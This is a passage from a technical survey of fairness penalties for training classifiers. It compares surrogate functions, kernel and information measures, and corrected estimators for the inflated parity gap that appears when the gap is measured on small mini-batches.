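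On six datasets, the method always brought the gap close to zero. Of the methods compared with it, only a non-convex method from Cotter and colleagues and a constant classifier included for reference did so as reliably. On Adult, however, every method that reached a near-zero gap had learned to give nearly everyone the same prediction. The continuity proof also requires a strongly convex training problem, which guarantees a single best solution, and neural networks do not meet this condition.

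Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021) found in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints* that a signed linear penalty can also make training collapse. Suppose 6% of group 1 and 1% of group 0 have some feature, and 1% of all examples have both the feature and a favourable label. Lowering the feature's weight by one unit reduces the difference in mean logits by 0.05. It raises the average cross-entropy by at most 0.01, because the loss rises only for examples with both the feature and a favourable label. Once λ exceeds 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, each further reduction lowers the total loss, so the weight keeps falling without limit.

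On Adult, the indicator for working in protective services sets this limit at a λ of about 0.066. The problem barely affects accuracy because only 4% of people have that occupation, but the cross-entropy becomes enormous. A neural network is more vulnerable because it can learn a feature that makes the limit very low. An absolute or squared penalty avoids this problem because it never falls below zero, but it can still reach zero while the hard gap remains.

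A single extreme example can do similar damage. Bendekgey and Sudderth added one point to an artificial dataset, far from the others, that the unpenalised model already classified correctly. The accuracy of the classifier trained with the linear surrogate fell from 74% to 53% at the same hard gap.

### Surrogates closer to the decision

Bendekgey and Sudderth recommend functions $g$ that behave better at the extremes. One is the sigmoid. It flattens out at both ends, so pushing a logit further and further gains nothing. Another, the log-sigmoid sum, starts by rewriting the hard gap as

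$$\Pr(\hat y=1\mid s=1)+\Pr(\hat y=0\mid s=0)-1.$$

It then replaces each yes-or-no event with a smooth curve that is never below it: $\log_2(1+e^{z})$ for an approval and $\log_2(1+e^{-z})$ for a refusal. The result is always at least as large as the hard gap, so pushing it below a tolerance pushes the hard gap below that tolerance as well. (A third surrogate, the log-sigmoid difference, amounts to giving examples different weights by group and label.)

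The guarantees are weaker than they sound. For the sigmoid, the same argument shows that the hard gap is at most 1 plus twice the soft gap. When the soft gap is zero, this bound is 1, which holds for any classifier. To guarantee a hard gap of at most 0.05, the soft gap would have to reach −0.475, which would put the formerly favoured group's average score far below the other group's.

In experiments, the well-behaved surrogates mattered most for networks trained from scratch. On CelebA photographs, with "smiling" as the label and sex as the attribute, the linear relaxation collapsed almost at once, and its log-likelihood (the negative of the cross-entropy) was about 1,000 times worse than the other surrogates'. It collapsed less severely on another face dataset and on Yelp reviews, where training started from pretrained networks. The log-sigmoid sum never collapsed but gave poorer probabilities,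 possibly because it penalises confident predictions. The sigmoid was slightly less accurate on the large datasets.

*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) makes the sigmoid steeper, with $g(z)=\sigma(wz)$. As $w$ grows, the curve approaches the yes-or-no decision. In the table above, where the soft gap is zero, $w=5$ gives a surrogate gap of 0.35, which has the right sign and is much closer to the true gap of 0.50.

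The drawback of the steeper sigmoid is that its gradient vanishes for confident predictions. For the applicant at 0.9, the slope falls from 0.09 to about 0.00008, so the penalty can barely move that score. Very near the threshold, the slope is five times larger than the ordinary sigmoid's. Yao and colleagues tested linear classifiers on Adult, COMPAS and a bank-marketing dataset, and found that the steeper sigmoid left smaller gaps than unbounded surrogates and varied less between runs. They attribute this to points far from the boundary, which have a very large influence on unbounded surrogates. These points made up more than 5% of Adult and COMPAS and were nearly all approvals. Yao and colleagues leave the choice of $w$ to the developer.

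### Comparing whole distributions

Another option is to penalise any difference between the two groups' distributions of scores. If the distributions match, the approval rates match at every threshold.

Kernel measures do this by comparing scores in pairs. A kernel turns the distance between two scores into a similarity, and the common Gaussian kernel is

$$k(p,p') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(p-p')^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

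where the bandwidth $h$ sets how close two scores must be to count as similar. Let $K_{11}$ be the average similarity over all pairs within group 1, $K_{00}$ the same within group 0, and $K_{10}$ the average over pairs with one person from each group. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = K_{11}+K_{00}-2K_{10}.$$

If the groups have the same distribution, people are as similar to the other group as to their own, and the squared MMD is zero. A common rule of thumb sets $h$ to the median distance between two scores, which is 0.2 in the batch with equal means. The three averages are then 0.676, 0.608 and 0.480, and the squared MMD is 0.32, so the penalty is active on a batch where the soft gap was zero.

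If the kernel bandwidth $h$ is very large, the squared MMD is approximately the squared difference in means divided by $h^2$, so the penalty again misses differences between groups with equal mean scores. If $h$ is very small, only nearly identical scores count as similar, and most pairs contribute no gradient.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence between the score and the attribute, using one kernel for each. With two groups and the simplest kernel on the attribute, it equals the squared MMD multiplied by $(n_1n_0/B^2)^2$. This factor shrinks when one group is small, so HSIC weakens relative to MMD, just as covariance does relative to the mean difference. Unlike MMD, HSIC handles any number of groups in one formula. *FairSplit* (2026) applies HSIC to part of a network's internal features and proves that it helps bound the largest distance between any two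 groups' mean logits. The bound does not carry over to decisions. In the paper's experiments, the balance between accuracy and fairness was stable across smooth kernels and a range of bandwidths.

Mutual information, which the "prejudice remover" penalises, sounds like a whole-distribution measure too, but that depends on what one calls the prediction. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *MIFair*, estimate it by counting. They treat a score of 0.7 as 0.7 of a "yes" and 0.3 of a "no", and add these fractions up within each group. For a yes-or-no outcome this gives

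$$I = \sum_k \pi_k\left[m_k\ln\frac{m_k}{\bar m}+(1-m_k)\ln\frac{1-m_k}{1-\bar m}\right],$$

where $m_k$ is now the group's mean score. Only the means appear, so in the batch with equal means the penalty is again exactly zero.

The formula does differ usefully from a squared gap. For two equal groups with mean scores of 0.55 and 0.45 it gives 0.005, and for 0.12 and 0.02 it gives 0.021. The ten-point gap is the same, but the penalty is four times larger where approvals are rare and the ratio between the groups is worse. (The chi-square measure in a method called FERMI is a close relative.)

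The count-based formula extends to many groups and to more than two outcomes. Monnier and colleagues trained on Adult with eight groups, formed from race, sex and relationship status, and the gap between any two groups was at most 20 points once λ passed about 0.16. They used all 33,916 training examples as a single batch to ensure every group was present, which avoids the mini-batch problem without solving it. On CelebA, with hair colour as a three-way outcome, the strongest penalty cut the measured dependence by 96% and lowered accuracy by up to 9.1%.

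The MIFair paper also compares its penalty with an earlier method that estimates approval rates from a smoothed distribution of scores. On 20 groups in Adult, the earlier method's accuracy fell to 76%, 68% and 60% as the penalty grew, while MIFair's fell only to 79%. MIFair left larger gaps throughout. Because 68% and 60% are below the 75% baseline for Adult, the earlier method was probably failing to train properly in those runs, so the comparison is weak evidence about which measure is better.

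### The Cauchy-Schwarz regularizer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, use the same three averages as MMD but combine them differently:

$$D_{\mathrm{CS}} = \ln K_{11}+\ln K_{00}-2\ln K_{10}.$$

MMD is a distance between the groups' distributions, while the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is based on the angle between them, so it does not change if all the similarities are multiplied by the same factor. In the batch with equal means, it is 0.58. For two normal distributions, it is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. This is a weak theoretical reason to prefer it, because a smaller value does not make a better penalty when the developer can raise λ.

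The experiments are stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues compared five penalties by training networks on four tabular datasets and one set of photographs, with ten random splits of each. They applied MMD to the networks' internal features and the other measures to predictions. They used the Gaussian kernel and the median rule throughout. Each cell below shows accuracy followed by the hard gap, both in percent.

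| Data | Unpenalised | Mean difference | MMD | HSIC | Mutual information | Cauchy-Schwarz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 85.6 / 16.5 | 82.4 / 1.3 | 81.9 / 2.5 | 82.9 / 2.7 | 81.8 / 0.7 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| Adult, race | 84.4 / 13.5 | 83.6 / 2.5 | 83.1 / 2.6 | 85.0 / 7.9 | 82.1 / 1.5 | 83.5 / 2.2 |
| COMPAS, sex | 66.9 / 13.2 | 64.2 / 5.8 | 64.8 / 3.1 | 63.2 / 1.8 | 65.0 / 3.9 | 64.3 / 1.3 |
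| COMPAS, race | 67.0 / 17.2 | 65.0 / 8.7 | 64.4 / 4.4 | 64.5 / 2.2 | 67.2 / 5.6 | 65.6 / 1.8 |
| ACSIncome, sex | 82.0 / 10.3 | 81.3 / 1.0 | 80.9 / 2.5 | 81.4 / 1.5 | 80.0 / 0.4 | 81.9 / 0.8 |
| ACSIncome, race | 81.2 / 10.1 | 81.3 / 0.6 | 80.2 / 1.5 | 81.4 / 1.0 | 80.3 / 0.4 | 80.8 / 0.8 |

The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty left the smallest gap only on COMPAS. Mutual information left the smallest gap on Adult and ACSIncome, usually with the lowest accuracy. The plain mean difference closed most of the gap on the two large datasets, and for race in ACSIncome it beat Cauchy-Schwarz on both accuracy and gap. On COMPAS, which has only 6,172 people, it left the largest gap of the five penalties. So the mismatch between mean scores and decisions is real but often small.

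Each cell is one setting of λ, so a method can look better just because of the λ chosen for it. The trade-off curves are a fairer comparison, and Liu and colleagues report that Cauchy-Schwarz had the smallest gap on them at most levels of accuracy. On Adult its gap began to rise sharply at about 85% accuracy, compared with about 82% for the others.

The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty's clearest advantage is on a different standard, equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people whose true outcome was favourable. It cut the equal opportunity gap between men and women in the Adult dataset by 73%. The other four penalties all widened that gap, and the mean-difference penalty more than doubled it.

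### Cost, groups, thresholds and settings

| Measure | Work per batch of *B* | More than two groups | Depends on the threshold | Extra settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean scores | Proportional to *B* | Add up pairs, or compare with the overall mean | No | None |
| Covariance | Proportional to *B* | One term per group | No | None |
| Steep sigmoid | Proportional to *B* | Add up pairs | Yes | Steepness *w* |
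| Log-sigmoid sum | Proportional to *B* | Add up pairs | Yes | None |
| Count-based mutual information | Proportional to *B* | One formula | No | None |
| MMD, Cauchy-Schwarz | Proportional to *B*² | Add up pairs | No | Kernel, bandwidth |
| HSIC | Proportional to *B*² | One formula | No | Kernels, bandwidth |

Although the computation grows with the square of the batch size, Liu and colleagues describe the overhead as modest. A batch of 1,024 has about a million pairs, but each comparison involves only two numbers. The bandwidth is more of a nuisance because it adds a second setting to tune alongside λ.

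It is usually better to choose the measure by whether the decision threshold is fixed. A lender with a fixed cutoff needs equal approval rates across groups only at that cutoff, and a penalty using a steep sigmoid centred there targets those rates directly. A lender who changes the cutoff as funds change, or who uses the score to set an interest rate, needs the groups' score distributions to match, which calls for a kernel measure.

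Matching the groups' entire score distributions can reduce accuracy more than the decision requires. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* for models that predict a number, such as a price. They require parity only at chosen score thresholds or quantiles (points such as the median or the top tenth). Their method adjusts a finished model, but a developer could get a similar effect during training by summing steep-sigmoid penalties at the few cutoffs the lender uses.

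## How wrong is the gap measured on a small batch?

Whichever measure a developer chooses, the training program computes it on a mini-batch that may contain only a handful of people from the smaller group. A few unusual applicants can then make the model look more or less fair than it is. Over many batches these errors cancel out in the signed gap, but not in its absolute value or its square, and penalties normally use one of those two.

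### Where the overestimate comes from

Let $\Delta$ be the true soft gap, measured over the whole dataset, and let $g$ be the batch gap. Suppose a random batch contains $n_1$ people from group 1 and $n_0$ from group 0, with at least one of each. The average of a random sample is right on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \Delta,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the batches the program could have drawn.

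Now let $v_1$ and $v_0$ be the variances of the scores within each group (the average squared distance from the group's mean). The mean of $n$ random scores has variance $v/n$. The errors in the two groups are independent, so their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \frac{v_1}{n_1}+\frac{v_0}{n_0}.$$

The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging gives

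$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = \Delta^2+\frac{v_1}{n_1}+\frac{v_0}{n_0}.$$

The squared batch gap is too large on average, by an amount that does not depend on the true gap. The excess disappears only if everyone within each group has the same score.

The absolute gap is also too large on average near parity. If the true gap is zero and half the batches give +0.1 and half give −0.1, the signed gaps average zero but the absolute gaps average 0.1. When the true gap is much larger than the typical error, nearly every batch gap has the same sign, so the absolute gap is about right on average. The squared gap is too large on average in both cases.

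### A phantom gap under perfect parity

Take a model that approves exactly 20% of each group. The smaller racial group in Adult is about 10% of the data, so a typical batch of 64 contains 6 of its members and 58 other people. A yes-or-no decision with a 20% approval rate has a variance of $0.2\times0.8=0.16$, so the average squared hard gap is

$$\frac{0.16}{6}+\frac{0.16}{58}\approx 0.029.$$

Its square root, about 0.17, is the typical gap measured on a batch when the true gap is zero. The average absolute gap is 0.14. Both are larger than the real gap by race of 0.12 that Han and colleagues measured on Adult.

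The phantom gap shrinks slowly as batches grow. These are the figures for a group with 10% of the data and the same 20% approval rate:

| Batch size | Members of the smaller group | Typical phantom gap |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3 | 0.24 |
| 64 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 256 | 26 | 0.08 |
| 1,024 | 102 | 0.04 |
| 4,096 | 410 | 0.02 |

Halving the phantom gap requires a batch four times as large. Reducing it to 0.01 would take batches of about 18,000 people, or 40% of the Adult dataset.

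The size of the smaller group matters more than the size of the batch. A batch of 64 with 32 people from each group would have a phantom gap of 0.10 instead of 0.17. Group sizes also limit how well the gap on a whole training set predicts the gap on new people. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) bounds the difference between those two gaps, and the bound contains the term $1/(n_0+2)+1/(n_1+2)$, which for a fixed total is smallest when the groups are the same size.

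Scores usually vary less than yes-or-no decisions, so the soft gap in the penalty is less noisy than the hard gap. If the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.25, the soft gap measured in the batch of 64 is typically 0.11 when the true gap is zero.

### What the extra term does to training

Over many small steps, gradient descent follows the average penalty, including the excess. It can reduce the excess only by narrowing the spread of scores within each group. The excess is smallest when everyone in a group gets the same score, but then the model can't distinguish between people in that group.

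Suppose the model is at parity with mean scores of 0.2, and someone in the smaller group has a score of 0.9. In a batch of 64 with six people from that group, this person raises the group's average by $0.7/6\approx0.12$. The group therefore tends to look favoured in batches that contain them, and the penalty pushes their score down. Similarly, the penalty tends to push up scores well below 0.2.

A simplified calculation shows how strong this can be. Replace cross-entropy with squared error, keep the two groups' means equal, and suppose the network can adjust each group's scores separately. The penalty $\lambda g^2$ then shrinks the spread of scores in group $k$ to a fraction

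$$\frac{n_k^2}{n_k^2+\lambda B}$$

of what it would be without a penalty, where $B$ is the batch size. For the batch of 64 with $\lambda=1$, this is 98% in the larger group but only 36% in the smaller one. A member of the smaller group who would have scored 0.9 gets 0.45, and nobody in the group can score above 0.49. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would reject the whole group even though the soft gap is zero.

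This is close to a worst case. Cross-entropy penalises such distortions at least twice as heavily as squared error, so the same shrinkage would take a $\lambda$ of 2 or more, which is still well within the range that Lohaus and colleagues tried. If the network cannot tell the groups apart at all, it has to shrink everyone's scores equally, and at $\lambda=1$ it keeps 84% of the spread. But networks trained with a penalty often learn to tell the groups apart, as Lohaus and colleagues found with photographs. At a batch size of 1,024, the smaller group keeps about 91% of its spread.

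### When the batch gap has the wrong sign

The table below uses the same batch of 64, with a score standard deviation of 0.25 in each group. It treats the batch gap as normally distributed, which is a rough approximation when one group has only six people.

| True soft gap | True squared gap | Average squared batch gap | Average absolute batch gap | Batches with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
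| 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.1015 | 0.300 | 0.3% |
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0215 | 0.120 | 18% |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0140 | 0.095 | 32% |
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0119 | 0.087 | 43% |

Early in training, when the gap is large, both penalties are roughly right. At a true gap of 0.05, the average squared batch gap is more than five times the true squared gap, and the wrong group appears favoured in a third of the batches.

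A wrong sign matters most for the absolute penalty, because its push does not weaken as the gap closes. At a true gap of 0.05, 68% of the batches push the groups together and 32% push them apart. The net push is about 36% of full strength, and it falls to about 15% at a true gap of 0.02. Near parity, the absolute penalty pushes harder than the squared one in any single batch, but much of that push cancels out across batches.

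Penalising the signed gap avoids the overestimate, because its batch measurements are correct on average. But the penalty keeps pushing the gap in the same direction after the model reaches parity, and Bendekgey and Sudderth found that it can make training collapse.

### Other measures have the same problem

Penalties based on whole distributions of scores are also too large on average. Rychener and colleagues prove this for a wide class of measures (Lemma 4.1). Each measure is defined by a family of functions that can be applied to the scores, and it equals the largest difference between the two groups' averages that any function in the family gives. If the family contains only the score itself, the measure is the absolute soft gap. If it contains every yes-or-no threshold, the measure is the largest gap in approval rates at any threshold. Another family gives the MMD.

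Write $D$ for the measure and $\rho$ for the penalty function applied to it, such as the square. The lemma is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(D_{\text{batch}})\,\big|\,\text{both groups present}\big]\;\ge\;\rho(D_{\text{true}})$$

for every batch size and every setting of the network's parameters. At exact parity, when the two groups have the same distribution of scores, the left side is strictly larger unless everyone has the same score.

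The proof has two steps, and each involves an operation that keeps random errors from cancelling. First, the maximum is taken separately for each batch, using whichever function best separates that batch's members, so the average of the maximum differences is at least as large as the maximum of the average differences. Second, $\rho$ is convex (it curves upwards or is straight), so the average of its values is at least its value at the average.

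With MMD, part of the excess comes from comparing each person with themselves. Those comparisons always count as perfect matches, which makes the groups look more tightly clustered than they are. At parity, the excess in the squared MMD is $(1-\bar k)(1/n_1+1/n_0)$, where $\bar k$ is the average similarity between two different people. For the batch of 64 with $\bar k=0.6$, this is 0.07. (Corrected estimators can remove it.)

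The lemma doesn't cover covariance directly. But for given group counts, squared covariance and the squared soft gap differ only by a constant factor, so they have the same percentage error. The lemma doesn't apply to mutual information or the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, but Monnier and colleagues say their count-based estimate of mutual information is reliable only if batches are large and contain representative members of every subgroup.

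### Batches with nobody from one group

All these formulas assume both groups are present. If a group makes up a share $\pi$ of the data, a random batch of $B$ people misses it with probability $(1-\pi)^B$. For a 10% group, this is about 3% with a batch of 32 and 43% with a batch of 8. Most of the remaining batches of 8 contain just one member of the group, so that person's score is used as the estimate of the group's average.

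More groups make the problem worse. With 14 equally common groups, the number Troxell and colleagues used on FairFace, a random batch of 64 misses at least one group about 12% of the time, and a batch of 32 about 79% of the time.

Code that doesn't check for a missing group divides zero by zero, which most software records as "not a number". Giving the missing group a weight of zero doesn't help, since zero times "not a number" is still "not a number". Magnini, Ciatto and colleagues (2024) describe a penalty method in *Enforcing Fairness via Constraint Injection with FaUCI*, and their pseudocode computes an average for every group without checking whether the group is present. They used batches of 500 on Adult. A group with 1% of the data would be missing from about one such batch in 150, so a program that followed the pseudocode literally could soon fail.

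Replacing a missing average with zero is worse than crashing, because people may not notice the error. If a batch contains only members of group 1, with an average score of 0.65, the program computes a gap of 0.65 and lowers everyone's score.

Skipping the penalty is safer but weakens it. For the 10% group and batches of 8, the program would skip the penalty in 43% of updates, so the effective $\lambda$ would be a little over half the value the developer set. Covariance and count-based mutual information behave the same way, because both equal zero when only one of the two groups is present.

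Even when every batch contains every group, the gap can be zero in each batch but large over the whole dataset. Suppose one batch has 2 people from group 0 and 6 from group 1, and the model approves half of each group. Another batch has 6 from group 0 and 2 from group 1, and the model approves nobody. Both batches have a gap of zero, but the overall approval rates are 12.5% for group 0 and 37.5% for group 1. Troxell and colleagues handle this by splitting the overall gap into a part that assumes the same group shares in every batch and corrections for shares that vary. Random shuffling makes such a large mismatch unlikely over many batches, but it could happen if the data arrive sorted, for example by bank branch.

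### How much batch size matters in practice

Magnini and colleagues say that larger batches estimate fairness more accurately but slow down learning, and they consider the batch estimate reasonable if the batch is "sufficiently large". Their own batches of 500 may be too small for a rare group. A group with 1% of the data would have five members in such a batch. Even at parity, with a 20% approval rate, the group's rate in the batch would differ from 20% by an average of 13 points. FaUCI penalises each group's distance from the overall rate, and the experiments weighted Adult's five ethnic groups equally. If the penalty used the approval decisions directly, the 1% group alone would add about 0.026 to it on average, while the target for the whole measure was 0.01.

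Buyl and colleagues measured the overestimate using a classifier trained without regard to fairness. They computed their smooth-maximum penalty on 39,133 test records, split into batches of different sizes. The average penalty was too large for small batches, but at a batch size of about 1,024 it closely matched the value for all the records. They call the penalty "mostly meaningless" for very small batches, which lack some groups entirely, and used batches of 4,096 in their experiments to be safe.

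That test probably makes batches of 1,024 look better than they are, because the classifier's true gap was large, so the excess was a small part of the total. A model already trained close to parity would need larger batches for the same relative accuracy.

Small batches can also make a penalty ineffective. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) tested three earlier parity penalties with logistic regression on Adult, and none of them beat a naive baseline at a batch size of one. *FairGrad* (2022), which reweights examples using a gap estimated on each batch, recommends larger batches where possible.

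The evidence on MinDiff, a method in Google's TensorFlow toolkit for responsible AI, is harder to interpret. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, conclude that MinDiff is "very sensitive to choice of batch size" in networks too small to memorise their training data. MinDiff targets equal opportunity rather than demographic parity, because it uses MMD to compare two groups' scores only among people whose true label is positive.

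Restricting the comparison to positive labels leaves even fewer people to compare. One task is to identify blond hair in CelebA photographs without missing blond men more often than blond women. Blond people make up 15% of the dataset and only 6% of them are men, so blond men are about 0.9% of the photographs. A random batch of 128 would contain about one on average, and 31% of such batches would contain none. With batches of 8, 93% would contain none.

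Veldanda and colleagues compared batch sizes of 8, 32 and 128. They adjusted each network's thresholds until the groups' miss rates differed by at most 10 points, then compared the error rates. Smaller batches helped only when the network was just about large enough to fit all the training data. The researchers attribute this to small batches making memorisation harder, so that a gap in miss rates remains for the penalty to reduce. Once a network has memorised every training label, its miss rates are zero in both groups and the MinDiff penalty vanishes. A parity penalty would not vanish, because perfect predictions can still have a parity gap. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the phantom gap.

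*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared batch sizes from 32 to 1,024 on seven datasets and found that accuracy and similar measures stayed fairly stable, while the effect on fairness was small and inconsistent. The parity gap grew with larger batches on two skin-image datasets, while the equalized-odds gap tended to shrink on CelebA. If the phantom gap were a serious problem in these experiments, small batches should have hurt predictions, but they mostly did not.

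The simplified calculation above suggests one reason the harm might be hard to see. With $\lambda=1$ and a batch of 32 split evenly between two groups, each group keeps 89% of its spread of scores. If the smaller group has three members in a batch of 32, it keeps 22%.

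## How can training correct for small batches?

The simplest remedy is a larger batch, but the phantom gap shrinks slowly as batches grow, and large networks leave little memory for large batches. Some remedies that keep batches small change how the program selects examples for each batch. Others change the penalty so that it no longer squares the batch's random error.

### Fixed numbers from each group

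If the whole training set is available in advance, the program can shuffle each group separately and draw a set number of people from each. Rychener and colleagues draw them in proportion to the groups' sizes. For race in Adult, every batch of 64 would then have 6 people from the smaller group and 58 from the larger. Every batch includes both groups, and the average cross-entropy stays correct apart from rounding, because each group's share of the batch matches its share of the data.

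Fixed proportions reduce the overestimate by avoiding batches with only two or three members of the smaller group, where it is largest, but they do not remove it. For a 10% group and random batches of 64, the average of $1/n$ is 0.188. Fixing $n$ at 6 lowers it to 0.167, which cuts that group's part of the overestimate by about 11%.

Equal numbers shrink the phantom gap much more, but the smaller group then supplies half of the prediction loss, and each of its members counts nine times as much as someone in the larger group. The developer can undo this by multiplying each example's loss by the group's share of the data divided by its share of the batch, which is 0.2 for the smaller group and 1.8 for the larger. Repetition is harder to undo. By the time the program has used everyone in the larger group once, it has used each member of the smaller group nine times, which makes their labels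 easier to memorise. (FairBatch also varies how many people each group contributes, but it does so to steer the model towards fairness, not to measure the gap better.)

### Leaving out self-comparisons

The overestimate arises because squaring multiplies a random error by itself. Rychener and colleagues remove those products. The idea is easiest to see with mean scores. The square of group 1's mean score is an average over all pairs of its members, including each person paired with themselves:

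$$m_1^2=\frac{1}{n_1^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}p_i\,p_j .$$

For two different people the random errors are independent, so the product is right on average. For a person paired with themselves the product is $p_i^2$, which is too large on average by the variance of the scores. Leaving out the $n_1$ self-products and averaging the rest gives

$$\frac{1}{n_1(n_1-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}p_i\,p_j \;=\; m_1^2-\frac{\hat v_1}{n_1},$$

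where $\hat v_1$ is the variance of group 1's scores in the batch, calculated with $n_1-1$ as the divisor. Doing the same for group 0 gives the corrected squared gap:

$$U = g^2-\frac{\hat v_1}{n_1}-\frac{\hat v_0}{n_0}.$$

The correction uses the batch to estimate the excess that squaring adds, then subtracts it. Each group needs at least two members in the batch, because a single score gives no information about spread.

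In the batch of eight loan applicants, the squared gap is 0.1225 and the corrected value is 0.1000. In the batch with equal means, the squared gap is zero and the corrected value is −0.028. At exact parity the estimates have to average zero, so some must be negative to offset the positive ones. Replacing negative values with zero would bring the overestimate back.

The correction has a simple effect on the update. The derivative of $U$ with respect to one person's score is

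$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial p_i}=\frac{2}{n_1}\left(m_1^{(-i)}-m_0\right)\quad\text{in group 1},$$

where $m_1^{(-i)}$ is the group's average without person $i$. The push on each person therefore depends on the gap measured without them. The table shows this for the batch of eight, with the gradient on each logit at $\lambda=1$.

| Group | Score | Gap without this person | Squared penalty | Corrected penalty |
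|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.267 | +0.0158 | +0.0120 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.333 | +0.0368 | +0.0350 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.367 | +0.0420 | +0.0440 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.433 | +0.0420 | +0.0520 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.450 | −0.0420 | −0.0540 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.350 | −0.0368 | −0.0368 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.317 | −0.0280 | −0.0253 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.283 | −0.0158 | −0.0128 |

The ordinary squared penalty tends to push down a high score in a small group because that score itself makes the group look favoured. With the correction, the push depends only on the other members' scores and averages zero at parity. This removes the shrinkage of the smaller group's scores seen in the earlier simplified calculation.

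The correction makes the penalty accurate on average but does not reduce its noise. For a model at parity, a batch with 6 people from one group and 58 from the other, and scores with a standard deviation of 0.25, the squared gap averages 0.0115 with a standard deviation of about 0.016. The corrected value averages zero, with a slightly larger standard deviation of about 0.018. Training has to average out that noise over many small steps. The method also requires a penalty made up of products of pairs. The absolute gap does not have that form, and Rychener and colleagues' proof covers only squared kernel measures.

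### The kernel version

For the squared MMD, the corrected estimator averages the similarity within each group over pairs of different people only. The average between groups stays the same, since nobody is in both. Rychener and colleagues use a version called the energy distance, which has no bandwidth to tune:

$$E = 2D_{10}-D_{11}-D_{00}.$$

Here $D_{10}$ is the average distance between two scores from different groups, and $D_{11}$ and $D_{00}$ are the average distances within each group. For scores between 0 and 1, $E$ equals twice the squared gap in approval rates, averaged over all thresholds. As with the MMD, comparing each score with itself makes $E$ too large.

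In the batch with equal means, $E$ is 0.15 with self-comparisons and 0.025 without them. With four people per group, most of the apparent difference between the two distributions came from the self-comparisons.

When data arrive as a stream, the program cannot choose whom to draw. For this case, Rychener and colleagues let the batch size vary. The program keeps adding people until the batch reaches a target size and has at least two from each group. If one group makes up 10% of the data and the target is 8, the average batch would be about 20 people.

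This stopping rule distorts the prediction loss. Whenever a batch runs past its target, the last person to join belongs to the scarcer group, so that group appears too often. Giving the two scarce members the combined weight of one person corrects this. For example, if the target is 4 and the batch ends at 7 people, the program multiplies the two scarce members' losses by 0.58 and the other five by 1.17. This makes the gradient of the whole objective correct on average, and with suitable step sizes the training converges.

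### Tests of the corrected estimator

Rychener and colleagues compared the corrected and uncorrected penalties in two experiments. In the first, they trained a small neural network on a regression task, using artificial data with ten features, one of which was the sensitive attribute. They changed the relationship between features and target after every 2,000 examples, as might happen in the real world. They used target batch sizes of 4 and 50 and repeated each run five times.

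With the uncorrected penalty and batches of 4, the test loss levelled off at a relatively high value after about 500 examples. With batches of 50, it fell more slowly but was still falling after 4,000 examples. With the corrected penalty, the loss fell faster and ended lower with batches of 4 than with batches of 50.

The second experiment used a dataset on drug use, with 1,413 people for training and 472 for testing, and was repeated ten times. Without a penalty, accuracy was at least 80% and the largest gap in approval rates at any threshold was about 20 points, regardless of batch size. The uncorrected penalty at $\lambda=1$ reduced the gap and slightly lowered accuracy, but the results depended strongly on batch size. With the corrected penalty, the results hardly changed across batch sizes.

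Some of the corrected version's benefit at the smallest batch sizes may come from having more people in each batch. The uncorrected version used batches of exactly the target size, while the corrected one added people to any batch with fewer than two members of a group. In the regression task, where the groups were equally common, a target of 4 gives an average batch of 5.5. Still, the pattern matches the phantom gap calculation, in which only the uncorrected penalty depends on batch size.

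Rychener and colleagues also measured the area under the trade-off curve, where larger is better. On Adult, a network with the corrected penalty scored 0.842, against 0.769 for an earlier method by Cho and colleagues that trains with biased gradients. On COMPAS, the corrected penalty scored 0.661 and the earlier method 0.667, a difference within random variation. The two methods use different measures of the gap, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the correction.

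A method by Oneto and colleagues avoids the small-batch problem by using the full dataset at every step. It scored about the same as the corrected penalty on the drug data (0.825 and 0.823), but took 416 seconds where the corrected penalty took 7. On COMPAS it took 38 minutes instead of 10 seconds, and on Adult it ran out of memory. The corrected penalty still compares scores in pairs, so its memory use grows with the square of the batch size.

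### FERMI: turning the penalty into a sum over people

FERMI, which Lowy and colleagues introduced in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, works even with batches of one person. It penalises the chi-square dependence between predictions and groups. For a yes-or-no prediction and two groups, this is a rescaled squared soft gap,

$$\chi^2=\frac{\pi_1\pi_0\,g^2}{\bar m(1-\bar m)},$$

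where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the groups' shares of the data, $g$ is the soft gap and $\bar m$ is the overall mean score. In the batch of eight it is 0.123. It depends only on mean scores, so it is zero for the batch with equal means.

FERMI avoids squaring with a piece of algebra. For any number $g$,

$$g^2=\max_{w}\,(2wg-w^2),$$

and the maximum is at $w=g$. If $w$ is fixed, the right-hand side contains $g$ but not its square, so a batch gives an estimate that is right on average. The program learns $w$ from earlier batches. The penalty's gradient then multiplies a quantity from the current batch by one from past batches, and their random errors are independent.

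The full method needs one such number for every combination of a group $k$ and a predicted class $j$. Together they form a matrix $W$. Let $f_{ij}$ be the probability that the network gives person $i$ for class $j$, so that in a yes-or-no task the two values are $p_i$ and $1-p_i$. Person $i$'s contribution to the penalty is

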